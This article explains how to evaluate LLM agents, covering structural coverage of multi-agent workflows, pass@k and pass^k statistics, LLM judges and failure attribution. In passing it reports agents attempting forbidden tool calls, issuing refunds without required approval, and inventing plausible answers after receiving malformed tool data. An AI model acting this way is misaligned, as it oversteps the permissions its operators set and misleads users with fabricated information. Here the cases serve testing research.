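# What evaluation suites for LLM agents should cover, and how to check the LLM judges that score them

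## Agents, evaluation suites and the meaning of coverage

A large language model (LLM) turns text into text. An LLM agent is an LLM combined with software that lets it call tools, such as a database query or a payment system, over many steps towards a goal. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, do research and operate ordinary computer programs. To find out whether an agent works, they build evaluation suites, which are collections of test tasks, each with a procedure for grading what the agent did. A suite's usefulness depends on which parts of the agent its tasks test and whether the grades are right.

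### One run of an agent

For example, a customer asks an online shop for a $150 refund on a broken lamp. The software around the model, known as the agent harness, puts this message into the model's input along with the shop's instructions and a description of each available tool. The model responds with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and supplies its arguments. This first call is to a tool that verifies the customer's identity. The harness parses the text, runs the tool and adds the result to the input for the model's next step. The model then delegates part of the work to a subagent, a second agent that looks up the order, reads the returns policy and reports that the lamp qualifies. The first agent then proposes a refund of $150. The shop requires a person to approve any refund above $100, so the harness holds the call until an employee allows it, denies it or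 changes the amount. After an approval, the refund tool writes to the shop's database, another tool sends a confirmation, and the model sends the customer a message that the money is on its way.

Any of these steps can fail. The model may pick the wrong tool, ignore the subagent's report, issue the refund before anyone approves it, or announce a refund that never happened. An early mistake can also cause a failure much later. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that an agent can misread an instruction in its first step and show no sign of trouble until it enters an endless loop, and that coding agents often take more than 40 steps to resolve one issue.

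The tools need not belong to the shop. Many agents reach them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications discover and call tools and data on separate servers. Anthropic, an AI company, released it in November 2024 and moved it to the Agentic AI Foundation, under the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *Two Years of MCP Builders*, count more than 700 million downloads of its development kits in a single month. In the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host is the application a person uses. It enforces consent, handles the user's authorization decisions, and creates a client for each server to carry messages between the host and that server. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), servers offer tools, which the model calls; resources such as file contents, which the application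 attaches; and prompts, which the user picks, for instance from a menu. A server can also request input from the user during a tool call. In the current version, which the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released on July 28, the server returns a question, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. The shop's refund server could request confirmation this way. The next version is due on March 30, 2027, according to Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026), in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*.

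### Tasks, trials and graders

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines much of the vocabulary of agent testing. A task is a single test with defined inputs and criteria for success, and a trial is one attempt at it. The transcript is the full record of a trial, including messages, tool calls, tool results and the final answer. The outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends. An agent may finish with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. The evaluation harness is the software that runs the tasks, records the trials and grades them. It is separate from the agent harness, which the suite tests together with the model, so a score always reflects both.

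A grader can be code, a model or a person. A code grader for the lamp would check the database for a processed refund of the right amount. Code graders are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they reject good answers that their designers did not foresee. One marked 96.12 wrong because the expected answer was 96.124991. A model grader reads the transcript or the result and judges it against written criteria. Human graders are the standard against which the other two are judged, but they are slow and expensive. One task can combine several graders. In Anthropic's example of a refund task, code checks that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, that the agent called the identity, refund and confirmation tools, and that the conversation took no more than ten turns. A model then grades whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and based its answer on the policy it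 had looked up.

Anthropic advises teams to grade what the agent produced rather than the path it took, since agents regularly find valid routes that nobody anticipated. That is sensible for most tasks, but not for those that require particular steps. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a benchmark with simulated retail and airline customers, compare the database at the end of a conversation with the one correct final state, and check that the agent's replies contain the required facts. They concede that an agent can earn full marks after issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which breaks the shop's policy. Similarly, a refund issued without an employee's required approval leaves the same row in the database as an approved one, so a grader can only tell them apart by checking the transcript or a log of approvals.

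### LLM judges and the two senses of calibration

An LLM judge is a language model that grades an agent's work. It receives a transcript or an answer together with a rubric, such as "the agent explained the resolution clearly", and returns a verdict or a score. Judges can handle free text and tasks with many acceptable answers, where a code grader has little to compare against. They also vary from run to run, cost more than code and make mistakes that affect the pass rate. If 60 of 100 trials are good, and the judge passes all of those and ten of the bad ones, the reported pass rate is 70% instead of 60%. Anthropic recommends using a separate judge for each dimension of quality, instructing judges to answer "Unknown" when they lack enough evidence, and calibrating them against human experts.

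Calibration in that recommendation means agreement with trusted labels. A team runs the judge on a calibration set, which is a collection of items that experts have already graded, and looks at where the verdicts differ. In statistics, calibration means that stated confidence matches the rate of being right. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) apply this second sense to agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. An agent should complete 80% of the tasks on which it states 80% confidence. To measure calibration, they sort tasks into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of tasks.

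A judge's agreement with experts and its calibration are separate properties, and neither implies the other. A judge that outputs only "pass" or "fail" may agree with experts on 95 of 100 items without reporting any confidence. A judge that attaches 60% confidence to every verdict and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated in the statistical sense, but it is wrong too often to be used for grading.

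### Before and after release

An evaluation suite is offline when it runs without real users. A team can run it on every change to the code or the model, repeat the same tasks as often as it likes, and include requests that would do damage in a live shop. But the tasks reflect what the suite's designers expect users to ask, and Anthropic warns of false confidence where real usage differs. Production monitoring tracks the agent in live use. It catches problems the designers didn't anticipate, but only after they have reached a user, and without a known right answer to grade against. Failures in live use can also supply tasks for the suite. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, which teams can look for in bug reports and support queues.

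Offline suites serve two purposes. A capability suite measures what the agent can do. Its pass rate should start low, because tasks that the agent already solves leave no room to see improvement. A regression suite checks whether the agent can still do what it used to, so its pass rate should stay close to 100%. A score of 60% is therefore a useful starting point on a capability suite but indicates a problem on a regression suite. Once an agent passes a capability task reliably, the team can move that task to the regression suite to catch later failures.

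### Why one trial is not enough

The same agent may pass a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday with nothing changed. Testers therefore run several trials per task and summarise them with two measures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. If the trials are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

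- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
- pass^k = pᵏ

If an agent succeeds 75% of the time, the chance that at least one of three trials succeeds (pass@3) is 1 − 0.25³, or 98%, and the chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is 0.75³, or 42%. Pass@k suits tasks where one good result is enough, such as coding when a reliable test checks each attempt before anyone uses it. For refunds, pass^k is the relevant measure because each customer gets one attempt and expects it to work.

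Because p is unknown in practice, a team has to estimate both measures from a finite number of trials. Yao and colleagues, who introduced pass^k, estimate it as the share of all possible groups of k trials, chosen from those run, in which every trial succeeded. If an agent passes six of eight trials, for example, 20 of the 56 possible groups of three contain only successes, so the estimated pass^3 is 36%. Cubing the observed success rate of 75% would give 42%, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average.

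One cannot calculate a suite's pass^3 by cubing its average pass rate. Suppose an agent always passes one task and passes another half the time. Its average pass rate is 75%, which gives 42% when cubed, but its pass^3 is the mean of 100% and 12.5%, or 56%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) make the general point in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that an average over tasks does not show how the chances of success vary between them.

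Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve agent configurations ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, for 60,000 trials. A single configuration's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the run. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness from its choice of words, did not make the results repeatable. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of being solved, the last two figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%. So the agent solved some tasks fairly reliably and others almost never, which the average alone does not show. The study used modest models, but the gap between solving a task once and solving it every time also appears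 with newer ones. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of analytical work in several stages, GLM-5.3-Flash got 54% of one group of 48 tasks right at least once in three attempts and 31% right every time.

More trials cure only part of the uncertainty. In Milletarì and Kundu's model, a suite of M tasks with N trials each is a sample from a wider population of tasks, and the variance of its average score is

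(τ² + v/N) / M

where τ² measures how much the success rate differs between tasks and v is the average variance of a single trial. Extra trials shrink only the second term. Suppose half the tasks in the population are certain passes and half are coin flips, and a suite draws 50 of them. The standard error of its score is then 6.1 percentage points with one trial per task and 3.9 points with ten, and no number of trials brings it below 3.5. Only more tasks do that, and even this assumes that the tasks are a fair sample. Trials cannot make up for a kind of request that the suite leaves out.

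### What coverage measures, and what it misses

Software testers have long had ways to ask what a suite leaves out. They call them adequacy criteria, and the best known is coverage. Consider three lines from the shop's refund program:

```
if amount > 100:
    wait_for_approval()
issue_refund()
```

Line coverage is the share of lines that the tests run. One test with a $150 refund runs all three lines, so line coverage is 100%. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that the tests trigger. It is 50% here because no test skips the approval. Adding a second test with a $50 refund, which skips the approval, raises branch coverage to 100%.

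Coverage records that code ran, but a test can run code without checking the result. To address this, a mutation testing tool inserts a small fault into the program, such as changing "greater than 100" to "at least 100", and reruns the tests. If a test that passed before now fails, it has "killed" the changed program, which is called a mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill. The tests with $150 and $50 give the same results under both versions, so they don't kill this mutant, but a test with exactly $100 that expects no wait would.

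Measures such as line coverage and mutation testing are as useful as ever for the harness, which is ordinary software, but much of an agent's behaviour has no code specific to it. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of a harness in which one line looks up whichever tool the model has named. A test that calls a search tool covers that line completely, so coverage would not change if no test ever called the refund tool, which uses the same line. The same is true of delegation when one function starts every subagent. Tests that approve everything can reach full line coverage of an approval step without showing what the model does after a refusal. A mutation tool can damage the code that carries out a handoff, but the model's choice of the wrong subagent is a fault with no line to mutate.

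Benchmarks alone do not fill this gap. Xiong and colleagues observe that most treat the agent as a black box and measure whether it completed the task. An agent can score high even if no task required one of its tools.

Coverage would suit agents better if it counted items at the level where agents make choices: each agent's access to each tool, each handoff between agents, and each possible answer to a request for approval. Each item is a coverage obligation, and a witness is the evidence in a transcript that a trial exercised that obligation. In the lamp example, the obligation "the agent receives a denial" has a witness only if some transcript shows a denied refund and what the agent did next.

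Such a list also has to include cases where the right behaviour is to do nothing. Anthropic learned this from web search in Claude.ai. A model that searches for almost everything would score well on a suite that tests only whether it searches when it should. The team wrote some queries that call for a search, such as the weather, and others that the model should answer from what it already knows, such as who founded Apple. Finding the balance took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the evaluation. Similarly, if every test customer deserves a refund, an agent that pays everyone gets a perfect score. If every refund in the suite is above $100, the suite won't detect an agent that asks for approval on a $5 one.

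Huo and colleagues state that "no widely accepted adequacy standard exists for agent testing", so it is an open question how many of these obligations a suite must meet. They report that practitioners rely on samples of transcripts, clusters of similar queries, failure rates they consider tolerable and their own judgement of edge cases, which makes it hard to compare testing across projects. *Skill Coverage* (2026) proposes an adequacy metric for agent skills, which are add-ons that extend what a model can do. Another proposal draws a workflow of several agents as a graph and counts which parts the tests reach. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps in AI Agents*, Dai, Openja and Shin (2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects and found that their checks concentrate on basic functionality and on restraining high-risk actions, but give only partial protection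 even against those actions.

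## Ten multi-agent workflows tested as graphs

In *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) represent a multi-agent workflow as a graph and use its nodes and edges to define what tests must cover. They tested this approach on ten workflows built with OpenAI's Agents SDK, a kit for building agents that pass work to one another. Four are OpenAI's own examples, and six are public projects by other developers. The workflows have between two and twelve agents.

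### From code to obligations

A program imports each workflow's code and records its agents, its tools and the links between them. No language model takes part in this step, so the list of obligations does not depend on a model's judgement. Agents and tools are the nodes of the graph, and there are three kinds of edge:

- An allowed-tool edge joins an agent to a tool it may call.
- A restricted-tool edge joins an agent to a tool it must not call.
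- A delegation edge runs from one agent to another that can receive its work.

The SDK lets an agent delegate in two ways. It can hand off to a second agent, which takes over the conversation, or it can call the second agent as a tool. According to OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs*, calling an agent as a tool suits workflows where the main agent should stay responsible for the final answer. Both kinds of delegation count as transfers along a delegation edge.

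The entry agent receives the user's message, and the obligations cover only agents that a request can reach from it by following delegation edges. An agent that a developer forgets to connect creates no obligations, so the coverage figures do not show the omission.

There are four criteria. Agent coverage requires every reachable agent to appear in at least one test. Allowed-tool coverage requires each agent to call each of its tools, so a tool that three agents share needs a call from all three. Restricted-tool coverage requires explicit evidence of what happens at each forbidden pairing of agent and tool. Delegation coverage requires a transfer along each delegation edge. All four use the same formula. For a suite of tests X and a set of obligations O,

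Cov(X, O) = (obligations in O with a witness in at least one test in X) / (all obligations in O)

If a workflow has no obligations of some kind, its coverage for that kind is 1.

### Thirteen obligations for an airline

One of OpenAI's examples is a customer-service workflow for an airline. A triage agent receives every request and has no tools. It passes general questions to an FAQ agent, which can look up answers. It passes seat changes to a seat-booking agent, which can update the booking. Either of these agents can hand the conversation back to the triage agent.

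| Agent | Allowed tool | Restricted tools | Can delegate to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage agent | None | FAQ lookup, seat update | FAQ agent, seat-booking agent |
| FAQ agent | FAQ lookup | Seat update | Triage agent |
| Seat-booking agent | Seat update | FAQ lookup | Triage agent |
| **Obligations: 3 agents** | **2** | **4** | **4** |

That makes 3 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 13 obligations. Suppose a suite has two tests, one where a customer asks about baggage and one where a customer changes seats, and the agents handle both correctly. The baggage test reaches the triage and FAQ agents, follows the edge between them and uses the FAQ lookup, which gives four obligations a witness. The seat test adds three more. The pass rate is 100%, but six of the 13 obligations have no witness.

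Two of the six are the transfers back to triage, and the other four are the restricted tools. In a copy of the code published by AgentOps, the seat-booking agent is instructed to transfer the customer back after a question unrelated to seats, so a test of that edge needs a customer who changes the subject.

### Why a missing call is not a witness

The FAQ agent doesn't try to change a seat in either of those two tests, but nothing in them gives it a reason to. If the absence of a call counted as a witness, a test in which the customer says only "hello" would satisfy all four restricted-tool obligations. Kahani and Bagherzadeh therefore require an explicit event in the transcript, such as a refusal, a block by the harness or an attempted call. A test of the FAQ agent needs a message that reaches it and gives it a reason to update a seat, such as a question about seating rules combined with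 a request to move to 12A.

The experiments use a narrower measure than this definition. A restricted edge counts only if the agent attempts the forbidden call, so the result measures violations rather than coverage, and a higher number is worse. When a probe produces no attempt, the agent may have followed the restriction, or the message may never have reached it. In the airline workflow, requests to change a seat tended to go straight to the seat-booking agent, which is good routing but leaves the FAQ agent's restriction untested.

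The airline workflow's score of 0 violations out of 4 also omits one. A probe meant to make the seat-booking agent use the FAQ lookup led the triage agent to try it instead. That pairing is also one of the four forbidden ones, but the attempt did not count because the probe targeted a different pairing. Counting witnesses across all the probes, as the coverage formula does across tests, would give 1 out of 4.

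In all ten workflows, the allowed and restricted edges add up to the number of agents times the number of tools, so every tool that an agent does not own counts as restricted. In the airline's original code, the triage agent has no tools, so its model would not normally see the seat tool. The evaluation harness gives the model a stand-in for that tool, which records the call and returns a refusal. An attempted call shows that the model would use the tool if it could, which is useful to know before giving all agents a shared set of tools. It does not show that the original workflow lets the call through. The tests also do not cover tools that an agent may use only with a person's approval.

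### How the tests are written

Each obligation becomes a test objective, such as "the triage agent hands over to the FAQ agent". When meeting one objective also meets another, a single test covers both. For example, a test in which an agent calls a tool also shows that the agent was reached. A language model then writes a user message. Its instructions differ by criterion, because some messages should lead to a permitted call and others should tempt an agent into a forbidden one. The message must not name the target agent or tool, because the aim is to test whether the agent makes the right choice, not whether it follows an order.

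The harness runs the workflow on this message and searches the transcript for the witness. If it finds the witness, it keeps the test. If not, the harness shows the model what happened and the model writes another message, up to five in all. The check is mechanical, so the harness doesn't keep a test just because its message looks plausible.

One objective took four attempts. In a workflow with a general assistant and a Spanish-speaking one, the general assistant was supposed to hand over when a user preferred Spanish. The first message, written in Spanish, asked for help with a translation, and the general assistant replied in Spanish. It also handled the next two requests itself. The fourth message asked for a reply in Spanish or a connection to someone who could help in Spanish, and the general assistant handed over. This showed that the edge can be reached, but the earlier attempts are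 at least as informative to the developer because they show that the assistant often fails to follow its handoff rule.

Coverage obtained this way is a form of pass@5. If a handoff occurs on 20% of suitable messages and the attempts are independent, at least one of five produces it 67% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a clean result is weak evidence that an agent avoids a restricted tool, because an agent that attempts the forbidden call on one probe in ten would make no attempt in five probes 59% of the time.

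### What the tests reached

| Workflow | Agents | Allowed tools called | Delegations seen | Restricted calls attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 3 | 2/2 | 4/4 | 0/4 |
| Message filter | 3 | 1/1 | 2/2 | 0/2 |
| Social media | 2 | 3/3 | 1/1 | 2/3 |
| Deep research clone | 3 | 1/1 | 2/2 | 0/2 |
| Ydmitry deep research | 4 | 2/5 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Research bot | 4 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 0/12 |
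| Value investment | 4 | 13/24 | 3/3 | 4/12 |
| Autopitch | 7 | 4/6 | 3/6 | 3/36 |
| Financial research | 7 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 7/42 |
| Octagon VC agents | 12 | 11/12 | 9/11 | 6/132 |
| **Total** | **49** | **45/65** | **31/41** | **23/248** |

According to the paper's results table, the tests produced witnesses for 69% of allowed-tool edges and 76% of delegation edges, and provoked a forbidden attempt on 9% of restricted edges. The abstract and introduction report 54 of 75 allowed-tool edges and 36 of 48 delegation edges, but those counts cannot be right for these ten workflows, which have only 65 allowed-tool edges and 41 delegation edges. The table has no column for agent coverage.

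Distance from the entry agent explains many of the misses. In four workflows, every tool is at most one handoff away, and the tests reached all seven allowed edges. In the Ydmitry workflow, the tests missed tools that were two handoffs away. The test generator controls only the user's message. To reach such a tool, the message must get the entry agent to choose the right specialist, that specialist to hand off again, and the last agent to call the tool. If each step succeeded 70% of the time, all three would succeed only 34% of the time. Any agent on the way may also answer the request itself, as the general assistant did in Spanish. Kahani and Bagherzadeh suggest showing the generator the full route so it can write a message that gives a reason for each handoff.

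Other misses have different causes. The value investment workflow accounts for 11 of the 20 missed tool edges. Many of its "tools" were handoffs that the program had recorded as tools. The harness could not call them as tools, so no message could have produced a witness. Without this workflow, the tests reached 32 of 41 allowed edges, or 78%. In the workflows where a coordinator chooses among specialists, most misses occurred when two specialists had overlapping jobs and the coordinator picked the other one. A developer therefore has to read the transcripts to tell whether a missing witness comes from a weak test, an error in the graph or a rarely used route.

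The 9% figure for restricted calls depends heavily on one workflow. Octagon has 12 agents with one tool each, which accounts for 132 of the 248 restricted edges, and only six of those 132 led to an attempt. The average of the ten workflows' rates is 16%. In the social media workflow, requests for recent viral posts could lead an agent to try a web search that belonged to another agent. In the financial research workflow, a request for a complete answer with verification could lead the planning agent to try to do the verifier's job. A developer can respond by clarifying the instructions or checking that the software blocks the call.

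### What a witness leaves open

All the figures come from single runs, so a repeat could change several of them. The same small model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the messages and ran the agents, so a stronger model might find better messages or route requests more reliably. Most of the workflows are demonstrations or research projects, and some needed changes to fit the graph. For instance, where ordinary code switched between agents, the researchers added a handoff edge to represent the switch.

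The tools were also stand-ins that recorded calls without doing any work. This kept unreliable outside services from affecting the results, but it means a witness shows only that an agent tried to use a tool. Similarly, a witnessed handoff shows that one agent passed work to another, but not whether the second agent did it properly.

A further experiment on the airline workflow shows that an agent can pass a structural check with a made-up answer. The researchers made each of two tools return either an error message or malformed data. An agent passed if it attempted the call, did not crash, gave a non-trivial reply and did not show the customer the raw error. The tests for both tools passed under both faults, but after receiving malformed data the agent sometimes replied with plausible content it had invented. An invented baggage allowance, for example, would pass this test. Catching it requires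 a grader that compares the reply with what the tool returned.

The method also takes longer as workflows grow. The whole evaluation took almost 11 hours, nearly half of it on Octagon. When each agent has one tool of its own, n agents produce n² − n restricted edges, so doubling Octagon from 12 agents to 24 would raise its restricted edges from 132 to 552.

### Do the tests notice faults?

In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) later introduced faults into the same ten workflows to see whether tests would detect them. For example, one fault deletes the handoff from the triage agent to the FAQ agent, and another lets the FAQ agent update seats. They tested 1,084 altered workflows in 29,601 runs. A test counted as detecting a fault if at least two of three runs differed from the original workflow's usual behaviour.

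They compared the full set of obligations with three smaller suites. The best one focused on agents within two handoffs of the entry agent, as a developer's quick checks might. It caught 72% of the faults that changed which tools, restrictions or handoffs appeared in the transcript, but only 56% of those that made a forbidden call possible. A new permission is easy to miss because everything that worked before still works. A suite with one or two tests per agent, meant to resemble a benchmark of task success, caught 56% of the first kind of fault and 50% of the second. A random tenth of the obligations caught 49% and 40%, respectively.

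The full suite was certain to score 100% on both measures, because the count included only faults that at least one of its tests could detect. It was also much larger than the other suites, so a fairer comparison would use an equally large suite of tests chosen in some other way.

In the second study, tests could detect 62 of 63 tool removals, which is hard to reconcile with the first study, where 20 of the 65 allowed-tool edges never produced a call. Removing a tool that an agent never calls should not change its behaviour. The new messages may have reached more tools, or some of the differences may have been ordinary variation between runs, which taking the majority of three runs reduces but does not eliminate.

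*FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for faults by having a language model read a workflow's code and prompts and list what its agents could do, alone and together. It then varies the inputs and settings, favouring variations that reach new behaviour, and two more models check the logs for failures. On 16 applications, it covered 96.9% of the listed interactions between agents and 91.1% of the listed behaviours of individual agents, and found 56 previously unknown failures. In one video-making application, a setting kept any agent from speaking twice in a row, so the last agent could never end the job after finishing the video. The coverage percentages are not comparable with the 69% and 76% above, because a model wrote the list. Any behaviour it missed is left out of the denominator, which can raise coverage.

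### AgentAssay's five measures

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a framework for testing whether an agent has got worse, measures coverage in five dimensions without a graph of permissions:

- Tool coverage is the number of tools that the tests call divided by the number available. If an agent has ten tools and the tests call three, it is 0.30.
- Decision-path coverage is the number of different sequences of actions and tool calls seen, divided by an estimate of how many are possible.
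- State coverage rises towards 1 as the tests bring the agent into more distinct situations, defined by its place in the workflow, its stored data and the conversation so far.
- Boundary coverage is the share of extreme tool inputs that the tests try, such as an empty list or the largest permitted amount.
- Model coverage is the share of the supported language models that the tests run on.

Nobody can count all the paths an agent might take, so AgentAssay estimates the total with a formula that ecologists use for the number of species in an area. If the tests have produced d distinct paths, f₁ of them once and f₂ of them twice, the estimated total is d + f₁²/(2f₂). For example, if they have produced 20 paths, eight of them once and four of them twice, the estimate is 28 and coverage is 20/28, or 71%. If the next trial takes a new path, the estimate rises to about 31, so coverage falls to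 67% even though the tests have covered one more path. The overall score is the geometric mean of the five measures, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

Bhardwaj acknowledges that tool coverage ignores how an agent uses a tool. A single call with trivial input counts as much as calls with many different inputs, and boundary coverage only partly makes up for this. Allowed-tool edges have the same weakness, since any call by the right agent covers the edge, but tool coverage counts a call by any agent. The value investment workflow has nine tools and 24 allowed edges, so nine calls could cover all the tools but only 38% of the edges. Tool coverage also doesn't measure whether the tests check that an agent leaves a forbidden tool alone.

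### Deciding whether an agent has got worse

AgentAssay's main advantage over the graph study is that it runs repeated trials and allows a verdict of "inconclusive" as well as pass or fail. Suppose a team requires a pass rate of 85% and an agent passes 45 of 50 trials. The observed rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the verdict is inconclusive. With 180 passes in 200 trials, the lower end of the interval rises just above 85%, and the agent passes.

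To compare a new version with an old one, AgentAssay tests whether the new version's pass rate is lower. It reports a regression if the fall is statistically significant and at least as large as a minimum, δ, that the team sets beforehand. It reports a pass if there is no significant fall and there were enough trials to detect one. If the old rate is p and the new one is q = p − δ, the number of trials needed for each version is

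n = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / δ²

where α is the accepted rate of false alarms, β is the accepted rate of missed regressions, and the z values come from the normal distribution. With α at 5% and β at 10%, detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes 215 trials of each version.

Requiring the observed fall to be at least δ weakens this guarantee. When the true fall is exactly δ, the observed fall is smaller than δ about half the time by chance, so the rule can flag only about half of such regressions, however many trials the team runs. Most of the others end up inconclusive. A team can avoid this by setting δ well below the smallest fall it wants to catch.

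AgentAssay can also use fewer trials by checking the evidence after each one. It keeps a running total that falls with each success and rises with each failure, and it stops with a pass at the lower limit or a fail at the upper one. When testing a pass rate of 90% against one of 80%, with the same α and β, each success changes the total by −0.12 and each failure by +0.69. The limits are −2.25 and +2.89, so 20 successes in a row give a pass and five failures in a row give a fail.

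In Bhardwaj's experiments, this test stopped after 22 trials on average, compared with 100 for a test of fixed size. But every agent passed every trial, which lets the test stop soonest, so the experiments do not show how well it detects a real fall in the pass rate. Another method compares 14-number summaries of the transcripts, which include measures such as tool use, length and cost. Bhardwaj reports that it detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time where pass rates showed none. Bhardwaj had yet to run tests with deliberately inserted regressions, so it is unclear how many of those changes would matter to a user.

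A team could combine the two approaches by running many trials of each obligation in the graph, instead of looking for one success in up to five attempts. It could then see whether a handoff that used to occur 90% of the time now occurs 80% of the time. At 215 trials per obligation, the airline's 13 obligations would take 2,795 runs of each version. Few teams would pay for that on every change, so it makes sense to reserve the repeated trials for the edges where a failure would do the most harm, for example by letting an agent change a booking it shouldn't.

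## Finding which subagent failed

A handoff can occur on every trial and the delegated work can still go wrong. In the lamp example, the subagent's check on whether the lamp qualifies for a refund can fail in five places:

1. The instruction: the first agent asks only for the status of the order, so the subagent never considers whether the lamp qualifies.
2. The context: the customer wrote that the lamp arrived broken, but the harness passes on only the order number, and the subagent applies the rule for unwanted goods.
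3. The subagent's tool use: it looks up the wrong order or reads an outdated policy.
4. The report: the subagent learns that the customer must first send a photograph, but leaves this out.
5. The parent's use of the report: the report mentions the photograph, but the first agent (the parent) proposes the refund without one.

The last two apply only when the subagent reports back, not after a full handoff.

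Such failures are easy to overlook. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without any hard error signal.

### Anthropic's research system

In June 2025, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described a product that answers research questions by searching the web and other sources. A lead agent writes a plan and starts several subagents, which search in parallel and return their findings. The lead agent then decides whether it needs more research. Finally, a separate agent matches the report's claims to their sources.

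Many of the early failures Anthropic saw began with short instructions from the lead agent, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". In one case, a subagent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. All three received a task and ran searches, so measuring delegation coverage would not have revealed the problem. Anthropic concluded that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task.

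The first test set had about 20 queries that reflected real use. That was enough because early changes had large effects. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt change that raises the success rate from 30% to 80%, or from 6 passes to 16 on 20 queries. The same set could not reliably detect an improvement from 80% to 85%, a difference of one query.

Anthropic used an LLM judge to score each research report on five criteria: whether its claims matched the sources, its citations supported the claims, it covered everything the user asked for, it used good sources, and the agents used their tools efficiently. Anthropic also tried several judges for separate components, but a single call that returned scores from 0 to 1 and a pass or fail grade was the most consistent and the closest to human judgement. It doesn't report how often the judge agreed with humans, and its guide to agent evaluation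 instead recommends a separate judge for each dimension.

None of the five criteria identifies which agent failed. If a report on chip shortages omits Europe, its completeness score falls whether the lead agent never assigned Europe, a subagent gave up on it, or the lead agent left out what a subagent found.

Human testers noticed that early agents consistently chose content farms, which are sites written to rank well in search engines, over lower-ranked academic PDFs and personal blogs. Anthropic added advice on source quality to the prompts, which helped. Anthropic doesn't say whether the judge had missed the problem or whether the rubric only later included source quality. Users also complained that agents were "not finding obvious information". Anthropic could not tell whether bad queries, poor sources or broken tools were the cause until it added full tracing to the live system.

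Anthropic's later teams are larger, and several have worked on tasks where software can check the result. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel. In September 2026, dozens of agents completed a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, November 2026) describes how 1,000 agents reproduced a formal proof of the theorem with general tools and a shared database. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that formalizing the proof took 30 hours.

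For the September proof, Anthropic kept each theorem's statement separate from its proof and added a plain-language description that agents could search. A formal statement is an exact instruction, and Lean can check the proof before another agent relies on it. A subagent researching the semiconductor shortage has neither advantage. Even software projects can be hard to divide. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which had swarms of agents build a browser game over 12 hours, notes that coordination gets much harder when agents depend on one another.

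### Fourteen kinds of failure

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces MAST, a taxonomy that sorts failures in multi-agent transcripts into 14 modes. Human annotators who labelled the same transcripts reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An LLM then labelled the whole collection of 1,642 transcripts from seven frameworks. In a comparison with human labels, it matched 94% of them, with a kappa of 0.77. These figures imply that chance alone would produce about 74% agreement, presumably because most failure modes are absent from most transcripts.

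System design accounted for 44% of the failures, including disobeying the task and repeating steps. Another 32% were misalignments between agents. For instance, failing to ask for clarification made up 6.8% of all failures, and ignoring another agent's input made up 1.9%. The remaining 24% concerned verification. Some systems had an agent to check the work, but its checks were superficial. One verifier checked that a chess program compiled but not whether it followed the rules of chess. Verifiers are subagents too, so they need their own tests.

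A MAST label identifies a fault in a run but does not show that the fault caused the run to fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the labels to newer models and found repeated steps in 71% of Gemini-3-Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. The taxonomy is therefore more useful as a list of things to test. A team can also make its own list from a fairly small sample of failed runs. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into six main categories, 11 subcategories and 26 detailed labels. Samples of 50 runs contained every category and subcategory, but only 81% of the detailed labels. The label for an agent misreading a tool's output was among the rarest.

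### Which agent, and at which step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Each run has two labels, the responsible agent and the decisive step, the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. The three annotators were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best accuracy from LLMs at the time was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step.

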